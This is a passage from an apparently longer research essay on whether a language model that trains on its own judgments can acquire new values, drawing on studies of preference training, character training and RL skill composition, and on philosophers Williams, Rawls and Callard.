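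This experiment shows that preference pairs can shift a model's values when the two answers in a pair express different values. The model in training did not write the pairs or choose the winners, so the signal came from outside the model. A self-judging loop would often lack such pairs. If 95% of a model's answers on a topic are neutral, four samples will all be neutral 81% of the time, and choosing among them cannot favour one side.

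### Mixing opinions in known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built 11 datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each.

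The experiments compared imitation alone with imitation followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. On reworded versions of questions in the training data, every method exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained mostly on one group's answers gave those answers more often than they appeared in the data. On questions the data didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction, but less. The exaggeration also appeared in the models' full answer probabilities, so it didn't come only from counting each model's top choice. It nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although their answers still followed the mix in the training data.

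They then tried to undo a preference. They trained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with party leanings from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then continued training each one on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic data. A second round of imitation on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version close to neutral. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version near where it had started, and strongly partisan versions needed data with a clear majority from the other side to become neutral. Some versions trained with GRPO couldn't become neutral with any mixture.

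The GRPO result fits the earlier account of coverage, because GRPO has no differences to learn from when a model always gives the Republican answer. Imitation doesn't depend on what the model samples, because the dataset supplies the answer. This suggests that the values a model holds most firmly would be the hardest to change with a self-judging loop, which learns from the model's own samples.

A reversed preference may also be easier to undo than it looks. Liu and colleagues took models that had first leaned Republican and then Democratic, and scaled down the weight changes from the last stage of training. In models with two stages of training, this flipped 59% of the Democratic answers back to the Republican one. The same procedure flipped no answers in models that had leaned Republican throughout. The first preference had apparently survived the later training.

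All these opinions came from survey respondents, and the researchers set the proportions. The base models initially had no measurable opinions, since they picked the first listed option on at least 95% of the questions. The study therefore examines how training magnifies opinions in its data, and it can't show whether a model's own verdicts would contain an imbalance to magnify.

Values can also pass from one model to another through text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer general questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned toward their teachers' opinions. In a closed loop, the teacher and student start as the same model, so this effect would matter mainly when the loop uses responses from another model.

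### Ranking one's own answers for character

The closest real case of a model judging its own values is character training at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Willison (2024), in *8th June 2024*, an entry on his software blog, quotes the company's description:

1. Claude writes messages that a person might send and that bear on a character trait, such as questions about values.
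2. Claude reads a list of traits and writes several responses to each message in line with them.
3. Claude ranks its own responses by how well they fit the traits.
4. The researchers train a preference model on the rankings, and use it to teach Claude the traits.

Claude therefore writes the prompts, responses and verdicts, while people write the standard. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just published research on how to give AI a personality* reports that researchers build and adjust the traits by hand, and closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour. The outside contribution is short but has a large effect, as with the two constitutions in Young's example.

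The list of traits also makes it easier to sample answers the model would rarely give otherwise. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 of a model's ordinary answers shows a certain trait, but half of them do when the list is in the prompt. A 95% chance of finding at least one such answer requires about 30,000 draws without the list and five with it. Training can then make the trait common in answers written without the list. Since the candidates already reflect the traits before Claude ranks them, the list may account for more of the result than Claude's verdicts do. Anthropic's account doesn't compare ranked responses with randomly chosen ones, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

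Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, a longer document about the character it wants Claude to have, plays a crucial role in training. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert stresses that such a constitution is an input to training and doesn't describe how the finished model will behave. He notes that the principles Anthropic published in 2023 came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research.

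*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public version of the approach. The researchers wrote constitutions for 11 personas. They trained three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) with DPO on preference pairs, then by imitation on synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. Because people wrote the constitutions here too, and the method combines several kinds of training, a change in persona wouldn't isolate the effect of a model ranking its own answers.

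None of these studies measures a model's values before and after letting it write and rank its own responses by its own standard. Roe and colleagues came close by scoring traits in every cycle of repeated fine-tuning, but they planted the traits themselves and used no judgments of quality. Wang and colleagues tracked political bias through generations of self-training, also without a judge. Anthropic describes something closer to this experiment on its page about Claude's character. It says it prefers to give Claude broad traits and avoid narrow opinions, and it speculates about letting Claude "explore and adopt its own considered views" from that starting point.

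## Could a value the model did not already have come out of this process?

A model that trains on its own judgments could gain a new value in at least four ways. A model that comments on people's short stories and nearly always praises them can serve as an example.

| What is new | In the example | If the reward is likelihood | If the model judges by a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response the base model almost never gave | Blunt criticism, once in 1,000 comments before, becomes common | Only if a critical comment was already among the likeliest single texts | Yes, if training samples such comments or generalises to them |
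| A changed ranking of responses | Criticism overtakes praise | No, at the exact optimum | Yes |
| An old standard in new cases | The model always insisted on accuracy in history essays, and now does so in memoirs | Only as a side effect | Plausible |
| A standard found nowhere in the model | A preference that no prompt could have drawn from the base model | No, at the exact optimum | Disputed |

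A model can come to apply a standard it already has to new cases. In Young's explanation of training with a constitution, the model starts to write by a standard that it previously applied only as a reader. A standard might also spread from one subject to another, but none of the self-judging experiments measured this for values.

A value the model did not already have is hard to define, because a model can lack a value in two ways. Having a value here means being disposed to prefer conduct that fits it, and a model may understand a value without having that disposition. For example, if a prompt described the honour code of an invented country, a capable model would probably rank responses by it, but it might not prefer such conduct once the prompt was gone. A model may also be unable to recognise conduct that fits the value. It then can't act as the judge, because a judge can't reward differences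 that the model doesn't represent.

### The case that nothing is new

The strongest argument against a new value emerging starts with a judge that stays fixed during training. In the formula for the optimum, the trained model's probabilities depend only on the base probabilities, the judge's scores and beta. The base model's weights and the judging instructions determine the score of every possible response before training begins, so with enough computing power, a researcher could calculate the final model's probabilities without training. The argument also holds if the judge is updated, because each new judge is the product of the previous round, so every verdict expresses a disposition that the model already had or that follows from ones it had.

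This proves that the starting model determines the result, but not that it already had the resulting values. Suppose the story model writes comments at 3 on a ten-point scale of bluntness and, as judge, prefers comments one point blunter than its usual ones. With a frozen judge, training settles at 4. With an updated judge, the usual level rises to 4, then 5, and eventually reaches 10. The original judge would have picked a comment at 4 over one at 10, so the starting model's dispositions led to a preference it would have rejected.

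That example is hypothetical, and even there the model could recognise bluntness from the start. The argument still seems right to conclude that a judge can't introduce a standard it cannot apply. But it also assumes that the loop is closed, that training reaches its optimum, and that sampling noise doesn't matter, and real loops violate all three assumptions.

### Text from outside

Every loop described so far took prompts as input, and most loops with a judge also took a written standard. In Young's account, a constitution selects among values the model learned from its original training text. A constitution could also describe a standard the model never applied unprompted, such as the invented honour code. If the model ranks its own responses by the code and trains on the rankings, it may come to prefer honourable conduct even without the code in the prompt. The value would then be new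 to the model, but it would have come from the person who wrote the code.

Prompts that contain no standard can matter too. A model with a general commitment to fairness may never have had to apply it to the question of who should get the last place in a clinical trial. Asking the model to compare answers to that question forces it to extend its own standard to a new case.

### Spillover between subjects

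Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another because both depend on the same parameters. In Young's linear model, suppose a constitution about kindness gives a judging direction that also points slightly toward deference to authority, with an overlap of 0.3. A base model that is indifferent between a deferential response and an otherwise identical one will choose the deferential one 57% of the time after training with beta at 1, and 95% of the time with beta at 0.1, even if no verdict in training concerned deference.

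This isn't quite a new value, though. In the linear model, the same judge would have picked the deferential response 57% of the time if asked, so training exaggerated a slight existing preference.

A real network might not generalise in the way its judge would have voted. Ding's small network settled on an arbitrary rule that had nothing to do with its task. Ding's explanation is that an update on one problem also changes the network's answers to others, in a pattern that exists before label-free training begins. If so, the network was susceptible to the rule from the start, which is different from preferring it. Such spillover can give a model dispositions that no judge chose, though the result in Ding's network was useless.

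### Combining abilities the model already has

Two abilities can together produce a third that neither contains. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the self-rewarding loop, tested whether reinforcement learning can find such combinations. They taught a model invented functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chain the functions together. The model learned chains it hadn't seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already had that task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of this. In a summary of the work, the researchers add that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to chain them either.

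*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment. Each problem chained three to five pieces of arithmetic over a finite field, in which numbers wrap around. Reinforcement learning helped only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model didn't improve, although it could solve each part.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly. Qu then trained them on chains of two to four operations, with a program checking every step. The table shows how often they solved new chains in one attempt.

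| Model | Example chains seen beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | None | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Gemma improved without examples because it had occasionally solved a chain by luck. Qu found in the logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. The two Qwen models had the same basic skills but gained nothing. This is another example of coverage, since reinforcement learning can build on a combination only after the model has produced it.

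Other models in the experiment saw the adding operation only inside chains. When Qu asked them to perform it alone, they succeeded 1% of the time or less, yet after 300 example chains they could use it correctly within some complete solutions. If values behave similarly, a model could act on a standard that direct questions don't reveal, which would make it hard to show that the model lacked a value beforehand.

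After reinforcement learning, models can sometimes solve problems that require larger combinations of steps than they saw in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained models handled more numbers than in training and unfamiliar arrangements of the steps, though some arrangements stayed difficult. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 512 attempts per problem. When the original model had sufficient basic skills, its trained version stayed ahead even at many attempts. But when the original model had already memorised the combinations, it caught up with its trained version within 32 attempts.

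The limits are clearest on problems that need a new approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but they rarely solved problems that required two of them together, and their scores on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. In the coding experiments in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models combined skills better, perhaps because parts of programs are easy to merge, but they still failed on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising separate skills may not teach a model to combine them.

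Training might combine values that a model already has. A model that values both honesty and confidentiality may answer a question about a friend's secret by lying or by revealing it, and only rarely by saying that it knows something it can't share. A judge might immediately recognise the merit of that rare reply, and training could then make it the usual one. The conduct would be new, but the model already had both standards behind it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments whose rewards are described here all measured skills and took their rewards from an outside check.

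### Chance

Sampling noise is the only part of a closed loop that the base model's weights don't determine. When it breaks a tie between two responses, as described earlier, the model ends up with a preference it didn't have before. But the noise doesn't create either response, and it provides no reason to favour the one that won. Philosophers who study how people change their values have treated that lack of a reason as a serious difficulty.

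### How people come to hold new values

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams ties a person's reasons for acting to what the person already cares about, which he calls their subjective motivational set. The set includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires. A man who wants a gin and tonic may mistake petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none, because his belief is false.

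On Williams's account, deliberation can change a person's set of motivations. It can remove a desire by exposing the false belief behind it. Imagining an outcome more concretely can also end the wish for it or create a new wish. Someone who wants an entertaining evening acquires new aims by working out what would make it entertaining.

Williams illustrates the limit with Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists he has a reason to join the army, though he hates everything about military life. If no deliberation could lead him from his existing motives to enlisting, Williams thinks the family's claim is false or means something else, such as that things would be better if he enlisted. Their rhetoric might still change him, but that wouldn't be the correct deliberation their claim requires. Williams doesn't say exactly where deliberation ends, and he sees no fixed boundaries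 between rational thought, inspiration and conversion.

Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's political philosophy, describes a process of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. When the two conflict, a person revises whichever seems less secure. Someone who believes that promises are binding may judge it right to miss lunch with a friend to help an injured stranger, and so add an exception to the principle. The same principle might later persuade them that they were wrong to excuse a broken promise just because a friend had made it. Different people may end up with different principles and judgments.

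In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) argues that making one's values coherent isn't enough to acquire a new one. A woman may conclude that her feminism commits her to caring about political activism and still not care about it. Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. Either a new value follows from a person's old values, and the person has only worked out what they already held, or it came from accident or outside influence, and the person didn't bring it about.

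Callard thinks this leaves out a third possibility, which she calls aspiration. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she contrasts two episodes from her life. She gave up vegetarianism because she valued being a good guest and her relatives in Hungary kept serving her meat. She calls this self-cultivation, since a value she already held determined what she changed. By contrast, she entered a graduate programme in classics without being able to say what she would gain, and worked through thousands of pages of translation to learn what was valuable about them.

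In the second case, Callard says, the standard belongs to the later self. The earlier self grasps it only partly, sees her own appreciation as defective and works to improve it, usually with help from people who already hold the value. According to an abstract of her chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, the reasons for such a pursuit are not internal in Williams's sense, because learning to value something can't consist in satisfying the values one already has.

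The disagreement may be narrower than that conclusion suggests. Someone with an inkling of what is good about classical music already has something in their motivational set, and Williams allows imagination to develop it. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a reviewer of Callard's book accepts that she describes a real phenomenon, but rejects her claim that it involves a special two-faced kind of reason rather than a reason the person only partly grasps.

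### Which features a training loop shares

Williams's account comes closest to describing a self-judging loop. Training starts from the model's existing dispositions and can strengthen some, remove others and produce conduct that the model rarely showed before. But a person who learns that the bottle contains petrol stops wanting to drink from it because of what they have learned, whereas a DPO update raises the probability of the winning response whether the verdict was sound or lucky. The written reasoning that accompanies a verdict affects training only through the choice of winner, unless the researchers also train on the reasoning.

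The loops described so far lack the two-way revision of reflective equilibrium, because they move responses toward a written standard that doesn't change. Meta-judging revised the model's verdicts, but people still set the rubric. A loop would come closer if the model could also amend its constitution when a principle conflicted with verdicts it gave more reliably. Such a loop could still settle on principles and verdicts that fit together but are wrong, just as a model can become almost perfectly consistent while its accuracy falls.

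In Callard's terms, training with a fixed constitution resembles self-cultivation, because the standard comes first and the later model conforms to it. But training on the model's judgments does change how it tends to write, whereas the woman who concludes that she ought to care about activism remains indifferent.

Updating the judge differs from aspiration, even though each updated model judges the next round. An aspirant considers her present judgment inadequate and looks for correction, whereas a self-judging loop trains on the current verdicts as if they were correct in every round. Researchers could imitate aspiration more closely by training the model on verdicts from a better judge whose standard the model can only partly apply. The better judge would fill the role of Callard's teachers, but the model would no longer be training on its own judgments.

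### Do people start with any more than this?

Someone might object that this comparison gives people too much credit. Everyone starts with an inheritance and an upbringing they didn't choose, and all their later values come from those plus whatever happened next. Callard describes how tracing a person's values to their source leads back through earlier selves that are less and less able to create anything, until there is no self left. If a model's values can't be new when they follow from its base model, then by the same reasoning no adult's values are new either.

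The usual reply is that people have experiences that correct them. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin will find out when he drinks it. Callard gives the example of someone who ends up in Osaka for unrelated reasons and develops a passion for food that his earlier values wouldn't have predicted. A model trained only on its own output has no such experiences, and when it makes a mistaken judgment, training reinforces the mistake.

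This reply is strongest for beliefs and expectations. A new situation can prompt a new value, but only if the person responds to it. Two people can eat the same meal in Osaka, and only one may come to care about cooking. Seeing someone suffer changes a person who already has some sympathy, and may leave another unmoved. To that extent the objection stands, and a model given new situations would be in much the same position as a person.

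It would be fairer to compare a closed loop with a person reflecting alone in a room. On Williams's account, that person can still change a good deal by using their imagination and noticing conflicts, but they can't discover that they misjudged something outside. The model has an advantage because its original training text records many other people's encounters with the world, but that text can't provide feedback on what the model does next.

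Conversations with users, the results of running programs and other people's disagreement would provide a response from outside the model. A new value would then come partly from outside, but so do the values people get from parents, teachers and friends, and those still count as their own. A closed loop is cut off from correction by other people and by events, and people rarely have to form their values that way.

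### Is a stronger lean a different value?

If training only intensifies a tendency, as when the earlier 60% lean in a moral dispute became 96%, the model still favours the same side. Callard would probably class a similar change in a person as progress within an existing value, since she counts overcoming weakness of will and living up to one's ideals as progress of that sort.

Whether that settles the matter depends on what else became stronger. Suppose the story model weighs candour and kindness equally, and one comment has 1 unit more candour than another but 1.5 units less kindness. The log-odds of the candid comment are then −0.5, so the model chooses it 38% of the time. If training doubles both weights, that falls to 27%. If training doubles only the weight on candour, the log-odds become +0.5 and the model chooses the candid comment 62% of the time. Strengthening every preference by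 the same factor doesn't change which comment the model favours, but strengthening only one can. A judge with a constitution will usually strengthen some preferences more than others, which is a change of values in the ordinary sense.

Even uniform strengthening can remove a disposition that someone could value. A 60–40 split on a contested question, for example, may reflect a readiness to present both sides. After five rounds with an updated likelihood judge, beta at 1, and one fixed wording for each side, the minority side's share would fall from 40% to about two in a million. The loop would then almost never sample that side for the judge to favour, so the model would keep the same preference but lose the ability to revise it by self-judging.

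Acting on a tendency is also different from valuing what it leads to. Callard draws on Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something involves believing it good, being emotionally sensitive to it, treating it as a source of reasons and experiencing these attitudes as warranted. A person can be strongly drawn to something they wish they didn't care about. Experiments on a model's outputs can't establish anything about emotion, but they can compare what the model writes with what it approves as a judge. If self-training makes the story model blunter while its verdicts on bluntness stay the same, the model has acquired a stronger habit. If its verdicts also start to favour bluntness over kindness in cases where they previously didn't, the change is much closer to a new value.
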